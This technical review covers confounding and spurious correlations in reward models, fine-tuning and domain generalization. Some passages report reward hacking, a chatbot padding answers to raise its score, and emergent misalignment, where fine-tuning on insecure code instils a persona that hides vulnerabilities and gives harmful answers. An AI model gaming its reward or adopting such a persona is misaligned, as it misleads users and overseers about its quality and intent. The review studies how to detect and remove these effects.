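Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained language model on a smaller set of examples, such as pieces of code. A reward model is a model trained to score answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and training fits the scores r₁ and r₂ so that

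P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If one answer scores one point more than another, people should therefore prefer it 73% of the time. Developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives a simple example of a spurious correlation. People usually prefer more detailed answers, which are longer, so length predicts preference even if nobody values length itself. A chatbot can then raise its score by padding its answers.

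### Confounding in preference data

The common cause can also be a trait of the person who judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that people often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. A user's expertise then affects both the prompt and the preference, and is a hidden confounder U if it is not recorded. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like technical answers.

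Suppose half the users are experts. Experts ask niche questions 90% of the time and other users 10% of the time. Experts prefer the technical answer in 80% of cases and other users in 30%. On niche questions, the technical answer then wins 75% of the time. If a latent shift reduces the share of experts to 5%, the technical answer wins only 46% of the time on these questions, but the reward model still favours it.

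Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case using a standard set of preference data in which some prompts ask for help and others try to elicit harmful answers. Each pair of answers had synthetic labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how often the judge's aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%. At 100%, the training data contained no mismatched pairs, and all three reward models scored below 55% on such pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

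Accuracy on mismatched pairs improved when confounding was weaker. A model with a shared representation and a separate output for each aim did better than one that took the aim as an extra input. Training the representation to hide the judge's aim helped further, especially when confounding was strong. But all three models received the judge's aim as data, so U was not hidden. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking users for their reasons or using their past interactions, either of which would serve as a proxy for U.

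Selecting the data can do similar damage without a confounder. In another test, the true reward depended on truthfulness and on how well the answer followed instructions. The experimenters selected training pairs to vary the correlation between these two qualities from 0 to 0.9, then tested on pairs where the correlation was negative. Test accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% as the training correlation rose. Neither quality was spurious, but the model could not learn how much each one mattered.

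### How an unwanted persona enters with the task

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace this to how the training examples were made. In their graph, the curator's intent, U, causes both the task (writing insecure code) and a persona that every example shares (someone who hides vulnerabilities on purpose).

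A model's answer to a prompt is a mixture over personas, just as P(Y | X) is a mixture over values of U in the stork example. Fine-tuning on insecure code raises the weight of the malicious persona for every prompt, including those unrelated to code. The cited evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the same code did not cause broad misalignment when it was presented as teaching material.

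The curator's intent is a common cause, but it has only one value in the training data, so comparing examples cannot separate the persona from the task. The GRASP method instead compares the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one, and relies on an assumption about whether the persona or the task changes the model more.

### Finding the persona without labels

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a simple update matrix ΔW to each of many weight matrices. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat ΔW as a sum of gradients, one per example, and write each gradient as

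αᵢ abᵀ + M + noise

The persona contributes the same pattern abᵀ every time, with varying strength αᵢ. The task contributes an average M, spread over k patterns of roughly equal strength, because insecure code covers many kinds of flaws. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into such patterns in order of strength, and GRASP treats the strongest one as the persona.

They prove that the overlap between this pattern and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match, is at least

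1 − 2‖M‖ / (ᾱ√k) − (a term that shrinks as examples are added)

where ᾱ is the average strength of the persona and ‖M‖ the overall size of the task part. If the persona is five times as strong as the task and the task has 16 patterns, the overlap is at least 0.9 in a large data set. If they are equally strong and the task has four patterns, the bound is zero.

The proof assumes that the persona is much stronger than the task, on the grounds that a malicious coder is less likely under the pretrained model than code is. Measurements in two 1.5-billion-parameter models do not support this. The strongest pattern made up 60% and 63% of the squared size of ΔW on average, so it was at most about 1.3 times as strong as everything else combined. It was 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the second pattern. If the first pattern is the persona and the second belongs to the task, the theorem guarantees an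 overlap of only 0.13 and 0.29. The true overlap may be much higher, but the guarantee is too weak to be informative about these models. The sum of gradients is also an approximation, because the gradients change during training.

A gap after the first pattern does not show that this pattern is the persona. The printed algorithm always removes the strongest pattern, which could be part of the task when no surprising persona is present, although Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that the method correctly identifies nothing in that case. They recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it.

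### Removing the correlation but keeping the factor

Earlier methods delete the persona's direction from the model's internal activations. This also deletes whatever the pretrained model used it for, which might include writing a villain's dialogue. GRASP discards the first fine-tuned model and trains again from the pretrained one. At each step, it removes the part of the gradient G that lies along the identified pattern:

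G − (aᵀGb) abᵀ

The pretrained weights keep what they already contained, but training can no longer strengthen that pattern. If the assumptions hold, this removes almost all of the persona's contribution and at most about 1/√k of the task's average, where k is the number of patterns. This upper limit is about a fifth for 25 patterns and half for four.

The table gives results, in per cent, for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The experimenters sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The last column is the share of new coding prompts on which the model performed its task of writing vulnerable code.

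| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Activation ablation, best published | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance. Blocking the labelled direction, which came from comparing activations on aligned and misaligned answers, reduced misalignment to 0.6% of coherent answers after one epoch, but much of it returned after a second. A model can therefore still learn the persona in another way when one pattern is blocked, though this did not happen with GRASP here.

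The result was less clear for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without changing how closely the model followed the style of the training data. Ablating activations during training, with a direction found in the same unsupervised way, cut them only to 1.3%, but the model followed the style more closely (2.85 out of 5, against 2.28 with GRASP). With 800 answers per method, the difference between 0.5% and 1.3% is about six answers.

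In the third test, the correlation came from how the experimenters selected the data. They kept all 2,385 financial Reddit posts that a language model had classified as right-leaning, plus 1,022 neutral ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on these posts raised the model's lean on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. GRASP also scored higher for the substance of its financial advice, at 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the pretrained model scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse as well as moving the model to the right.

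### Debiasing a reward model with a recorded attribute

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to remove unwanted features before training the reward model. They assume a text X is an invertible function of latent variables S and Z, X = g(S, Z), and that a recorded attribute A, such as length, affects Z but is independent of S. They aim to recover S and score answers from it alone.

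They prove that the learned S is an invertible function of the true S, with none of Z mixed in, if the distribution of Z varies enough with A. Specifically, for each set of latent values whose definition involves Z, there must be two values of A that give the set different probabilities. They say that two values of A can be enough, whereas earlier work needed at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of coordinates in Z.

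This condition is too strong for an attribute with two values. Suppose that Z is normal with variance 1, and that A moves its mean from 0 to 1. Z then lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.34 for both values of A, which violates the condition. The conclusion also fails, because (Z − ½)² has the same distribution for both values of A. If S and Z are otherwise unrelated, a model that learns S + (Z − ½)² instead of S fits equally well. With continuous latent variables, there are sets that have the same probability under every value of A, for any finite number of values.

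The assumption that A and S are independent also rules out many real cases. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, accuracy is statistically dependent on length, so the method treats accuracy as spurious. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where a hidden confounder affects both length and quality. It fits better when judges reward length and length is unrelated to quality.

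A second theorem does without A and uses several judges, each of whom rewards a linear combination of some of the latent variables. If one judge values accuracy and length and another values accuracy and politeness, only accuracy is common to both. The theorem recovers the shared variables if the judges' weights vary enough, but a bias common to all the judges would count as a true preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a possible source of such a bias, which is stress from shared working conditions. If σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, the recorded preference is an average over mental states s:

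P(answer 1 preferred) = E[ σ(r₁(s) − r₂(s)) ]

Adding more judges does not remove the bias if stressful conditions push them all in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no measurements yet.

### Training and testing the debiased model

Ng and colleagues implement only the first theorem, in a method called CARD, which has two stages:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the texts, with BERT as the basis of the encoder and GPT-2 as the basis of the decoder. The prior for Z depends on A, and a penalty discourages dependence between the learned S and A.
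2. Train a small network to predict preferences from the learned S.

In simulations with a two-valued attribute, the learned and true S predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. The tests on text used two artificial correlations, neither of which involved a natural hidden confounder. The experimenters created one by adding "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers, and the other by selecting shoe reviews so that the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size.

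The table gives the lowest accuracy across test sets in which the correlation weakened or reversed.

| Reward model | Added phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With a penalty on dependence between reward and attribute | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only trained model to beat random scores on both tasks, though not by much. Separating S from Z seems to matter, because a reward model trained on both reached only 0.55 on the shoe reviews.

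The theorem does not explain these gains. If the two types of prompt were equally common in the first test, 80% of the answers with the added phrase were correct, compared with 40% of the others. Correctness therefore depended on the attribute, which the theorem does not allow for S. The guarantee has a more basic problem with language models of any size, because a continuous set of latent values cannot correspond one-to-one with a countable set of texts. Ng and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a chatbot.

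### What happens in later training

Training a language model changes the answers that the reward model has to score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature.

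*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how reward models affect later training, using 7-billion-parameter models. Its method, CausalRM, splits a text's representation into two parts and scores only the first. On new sets of mathematics problems, a model trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% correctly, compared with 83.1% for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 88.5% for one trained with the best alternative. When the researchers attached a stock opening phrase to most of the preferred answers in training, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on test pairs from the same source, while the ordinary reward model lost 11.4.

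Yang and colleagues offer no identifiability theorem, and their graph includes no cause for the correlation between unwanted features and preferences. Their training objective does not clearly remove these features either. It penalises the second part of the representation for containing anything that predicts preference, while a reconstruction term requires the two parts together to keep the information in the text. A stock phrase that predicts preference should therefore move into the first part, which determines the score. A limit on how much information the first part can hold may counteract this.

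## Tests on real data: when discarding spurious features helps and when it hurts

When experimenters plant a stock phrase or a colour cue in the data, they know that it will stop predicting the label in the new domain. With real data, nobody knows in advance which features will stop being predictive. A feature that does not cause the label may predict it just as well in the new domain, and a model that discards such a feature loses accuracy with no benefit.

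### Two results from 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and CORAL, on DomainBed, their benchmark of seven image collections. Every method used the same network architectures, the same random changes to the training images and 20 random hyperparameter settings for each test domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

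The table gives average accuracy in per cent under three rules for choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

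No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the collections. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, which suggests that earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak version of ERM. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM.

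DomainBed, however, is a weak test for hidden confounders. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is its only dataset where the domain clearly affects how images relate to labels. In the others, the domain mainly changes how the images look, as when sketches replace photographs.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave a theoretical reason to expect little from IRM. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and the image is an invertible function of two groups of features:

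S = y · μ + noise

Z = y · μₑ + noise

The link between S and the label is the same in every domain, while μₑ varies. If the image is a linear function of S and Z, and there are more training domains than coordinates in Z, IRM finds the predictor that uses only S. With fewer domains, its predictor also uses Z.

Suppose Z consists of the greenness and brightness of the background, with equal noise in both. For cows (y = 1), their means are (2, 1) in one training domain and (1, 2) in the other, and for camels (y = −1) the signs are reversed. The sum of the two features then has mean 3y in both domains, so it looks invariant, and IRM keeps it because it reduces the error. In a new domain where the means for cows are (−1, −2), the sum predicts the wrong animal. A third training domain with means of (1, 1) for cows would reveal the problem, because the sum would have mean 2y there, and no other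 weighting of the two features is stable across all three domains.

Photographs have many background features, and PACS provides only three training domains. Colored MNIST has one misleading feature and two training domains, which may help explain why IRM can do well on it.

When images depend nonlinearly on the latent variables, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can almost satisfy the IRM penalty and nearly match the best invariant predictor in training, yet behave like ERM on almost all images from a sufficiently different domain. The IRM objective therefore allows this failure, but the proof doesn't show that training will usually lead to it.

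Later methods have beaten ERM on DomainBed, but one of them, causal balancing, made most of its gain on Colored MNIST. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact (cited in Zuo and Wang, 2026, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*).

### Causal features against all features

Tables of personal data make it possible to test the causal idea without learning a representation, because each column has a name and a researcher can judge whether it causes the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort the features:

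- A **causal** feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The **arguably causal** set adds features that may also be affected by the label, and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- An **anti-causal** feature is almost certainly an effect of the label.

For diabetes, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal.

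The strict definition leaves few features, as three of the tasks illustrate:

| Task | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |

Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training and the new domains. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than causal models did. Causal models lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the majority outcome for everyone. In seven tasks, causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome.

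The arguably causal set did better than the strict one, and its fall in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks. For income, the strict set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It omits education, occupation and working hours because income might affect them too. The theory that favours causal prediction requires every direct cause of the label, so a model without occupation or working hours tests it poorly. Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory but contradict the idea that such data meet its assumptions.

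In the five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the label), adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, even though models using only anti-causal features did no better in training than a constant prediction.

Five related automatic methods, including IRM and REx, never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough training domains. The PC algorithm, a standard automatic method for finding causal graphs, found causes of the label in only four of 14 tasks. It identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

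Nastl and Hardt suggest that the full set of features may do well because, if the domains are positive reweightings of each other, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not in general. In the stork example, both domains contain every combination of storks and births, so each is a positive reweighting of the other, but the best guess for a region with many storks changes from a high birth rate to a low one.

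### Mild shifts and misclassified features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply to Nastl and Hardt that the supposedly causal features were often the unstable ones. They examined the three tasks where causal features did worst relative to the full set. In the income task, the label's relationship with two "causal" features, race and place of birth, changed greatly between domains, while its relationship with many non-causal features hardly changed. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or missed hidden confounders.

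Misclassified features alone are unlikely to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly. All the random subsets that did so left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of the label. Hidden confounding is harder to rule out, and they acknowledge it may be present.

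The size of the shift matters too. Machlanski and colleagues simulate a label

y = ax + s · (b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r contains the others, and s is 1 in training. Take a single r, let both coefficients be 1 and let every variable have variance 1. A model with both features then has an error of 1 + (1 − s)², compared with 1 + s² for a model with x alone. If s stays at 1, discarding r doubles the error from 1 to 2. If s falls to −1, discarding r cuts the error from 5 to 2. Discarding r pays only if s falls below ½, so its link with the label must lose more than half its strength.

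Although r is described as non-causal, it enters the printed equation for y in the same way as x. The simulation therefore shows the harm of relying on an unstable feature, whether or not that feature is a cause.

Their diagnosis also can't help someone choose features in advance, because measuring how a feature's relationship with the label changes requires labels from the new domain. Comparing several training domains could reveal some unstable features earlier, but only if the same kind of shift had already occurred between those domains.

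### Using a spurious feature to replace a missing cause

Zuo and Wang explain how a non-causal feature can be useful when a cause of the label is missing. In their main example, the label has two causes, U and C, but only C is recorded:

Y = U + C + N

X = U − C + E

U, C, N and E are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but U is a hidden common cause of both, so X carries information about U. For instance, X could be a laboratory result that reflects an unrecorded physical condition.

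In training, the best predictor that uses both features is (3C + X)/2. The table compares its mean squared error with that of the best predictor that uses only C. Both keep their training coefficients.

| Domain | C only | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of U raised by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Var(E) = 9 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Var(U) = 9 | 10 | 3.5 |

Extra noise in X makes it better to drop X, while either change in U makes X more valuable. The linear model of blood pressure had the same trade-off, but here the user chooses between sets of features instead of slopes.

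If Var(U) stays at 1, Zuo and Wang show that dropping X is better exactly when

Var(X) − Var(C) > [2 + (2 − β)m²] / β

where β is the coefficient of X in training and m is the change in the mean of U. Here β is ½, so the threshold is 4 when m is 0. The left-hand side is 1 + Var(E), so it is better to drop X once Var(E) exceeds 3.

Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), learns such a rule from many training domains:

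1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training domain, for example by their variances and correlations, and measure every predictor's error there.
3. Train a selector, such as a decision tree, to choose a predictor from the summary so that the average error is as low as possible.
4. In a new domain, compute the summary from a batch of unlabelled cases and use the predictor that the selector chooses, or a weighted average of several.

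The selector can learn when to drop a feature without being given labels for which features are causes, but only if the link that makes the feature useful fails in some of the training domains.

### How far unlabelled data can guide the choice

The last two rows of the table show the limit of this approach. C and X have the same distribution in both domains, with Var(X) equal to 11, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish them. But the right choice is to drop X in one domain and keep it in the other. Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on unlabelled features can be right in both. Their main simulations never change Var(U), so this problem does not arise in them. When they simulated such pairs of shifts, EACS could not match the better fixed predictor in both cases.

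In linear models where domains differ in means or added noise, the means and covariances of the features provably determine the best choice if any two shifts that change the features in the same way also have the same effect on the mean of Y and on its covariance with the features.

A separate theorem compares the learned selector with the best one available to the method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra error is at most

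4rₘ + 2B√(log(1/δ) / 2m) + 2aₙ + (optimisation error)

Here m is the number of training domains, n is the number of cases in each, and B is the largest possible squared error. The term rₘ grows with the flexibility of the predictors and selectors, and aₙ measures the inaccuracy of estimating each predictor's error from n cases. The theorem assumes that all domains, including the new one, are independent draws from the same population.

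This guarantee needs many domains. With three training domains and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 1.41B, which is more than the largest possible error. With 584 domains, the second term falls to 0.10B.

### Results for bike rentals and income

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as a domain, and on census data, treating each state as a domain. The bike data had four weather features and the census data had 590 columns. The table gives mean squared error in held-out domains.

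| Method | Bike rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| All coefficients vary with the summary | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Invariant causal prediction tests which sets of features have a stable relationship with the label across domains, then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. It kept none of the weather features, so it predicted the same average for every hour.

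EACS had 3.7% less error than least squares for bikes and 0.4% less for income. The more flexible method, which adjusts every coefficient to the new domain, did better on both, though its lead for income was negligible. But it was less reliable. When a simple fixed summary replaced the learned one, its income error rose to 1.18, mainly because Alaska's summary was far outside the training range. Its error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares.

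In simulations, the flexible method performed best when the training shifts were as large as the test shifts and there were few irrelevant features. EACS performed best when there were five or more irrelevant features, or when the training shifts were much smaller than the test shifts.

Neither real data set directly tests the explanation based on a missing cause, because nobody identified the missing cause or checked whether a particular feature had stopped tracking it. The four weather features are themselves plausible causes of bike rentals. EACS also used a batch of unlabelled data from each new domain, which least squares did not.

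### Choosing the invariance from the data

Behnam and Wang try to avoid specifying the causal graph in advance. Their method, structure-agnostic causal representation learning (SaCRL), considers three conditions on a representation φ(X), including the two from their clinical example:

- φ(X) is independent of the domain given the label (the condition for symptoms).
- The label is independent of the domain given φ(X) (the condition for biomarkers).
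- φ(X) is independent of the domain, which suits cases where a hidden confounder affects both the label and another latent variable behind the features.

For each condition, the method computes a violation V, a measure of dependence that should be zero when the condition holds. Training minimises

average error in the worst half of the domains + λ · softmin(V₁, V₂, V₃)

where softmin = −(1/β) log Σₖ exp(−βVₖ). For a large β, this is close to the smallest violation. Training starts with a small β and increases it gradually, so that noisy early estimates do not settle the choice.

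The idea is that only the right condition can be satisfied without losing useful information. A constant representation would trivially satisfy the first and third conditions, so training starts from an ERM model that already predicts well.

In simulations with 5,000 samples, SaCRL chose the right condition at least 95% of the time. In one set of simulations with 2,000 samples, its accuracy fell from 89% with three training domains to 71.5% with two.

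Behnam and Wang also used Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. CIRCE, an earlier method, always imposes the first condition.

| Method | Condition | Test accuracy, per cent (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 27.2 (11.3) |
| IRM | Second | 21.3 (13.2) |
| V-REx | Equal risks | 24.3 (12.8) |
| CIRCE | First | 10.3 (0.5) |
| SaCRL | Chosen from the data | 45.2 (10.0) |

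SaCRL beat ERM by 18 points, but the two classes are balanced, so random guessing would score about 50%. SaCRL relied less on colour but had not learned to classify the digits reliably.

Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low score to its use of the wrong condition, but the gap between IRM and ERM is only half a standard deviation. SaCRL chose the first condition in 92% of runs, yet CIRCE, which imposes the same condition, did no better than a classifier that uses only colour. Choosing the right condition therefore cannot by itself explain SaCRL's lead. Behnam and Wang also chose λ from four values by accuracy in the test domain, which could not help ERM because it has no λ.

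On three DomainBed collections, Behnam and Wang kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only the layers after it. SaCRL beat ERM by 64.3% to 62.2% on PACS, 78.7% to 74.3% on VLCS and 59.6% to 56.5% on Office-Home. But six years earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7%, 77.4% and 67.5% on these collections by using ERM to train all of a larger network. When Behnam and Wang trained their whole network in one of the PACS tests, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

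The PACS data also did not fit any of the three conditions exactly. SaCRL chose the first condition when the test images were art or sketches and the second when they were photographs or cartoons, but statistical tests rejected even the best-fitting condition in all four cases.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a confounder model needs a confounder that the experimenters record, hide from the models and shift by a known amount. Prashant and colleagues came close to this with census data, using disability, age or state as the hidden variable. Most benchmarks lack such a variable. For example, New England differs from the rest of the United States in many ways, so a poor result there does not show whether a model handled the confounder U badly or failed for another reason.

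The experimenters should also shift the features and the confounder separately. In the example from Zuo and Wang, extra noise in X favours a model that discards it, while extra variation in U favours a model that keeps it. A test with only one of these shifts could make either model look better, depending on the shift. Each shift should also come in several sizes, including zero, to show how much worse the method performs when nothing changes. Predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system, a task that Nastl and Hardt recommend, could test a shift in the features on real data. Such a change can alter how staff record a measurement even if the patients stay the same.

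For a fair comparison, ERM needs the same network, tuning effort and data as the method under test. If the method uses unlabelled cases from the new domain, at least one baseline should use them too. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra data rather than the causal model.

The hardest requirement is choosing settings without test labels. In the usual version of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour scores 85% on a pooled validation set, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75%, so selecting by validation accuracy favours the wrong classifier. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this problem explains much of why existing methods perform worse in DomainBed's results. Holding out one of the two training domains for validation does not help, because a colour-only classifier still scores 80% or 90% there.

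Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers clearly mark any results that relied on test labels. For Colored MNIST, one such rule would be to record the colour of each validation image and weight the four combinations of colour and label equally. The colour classifier would then score 50%, while the shape classifier could still score 75%.
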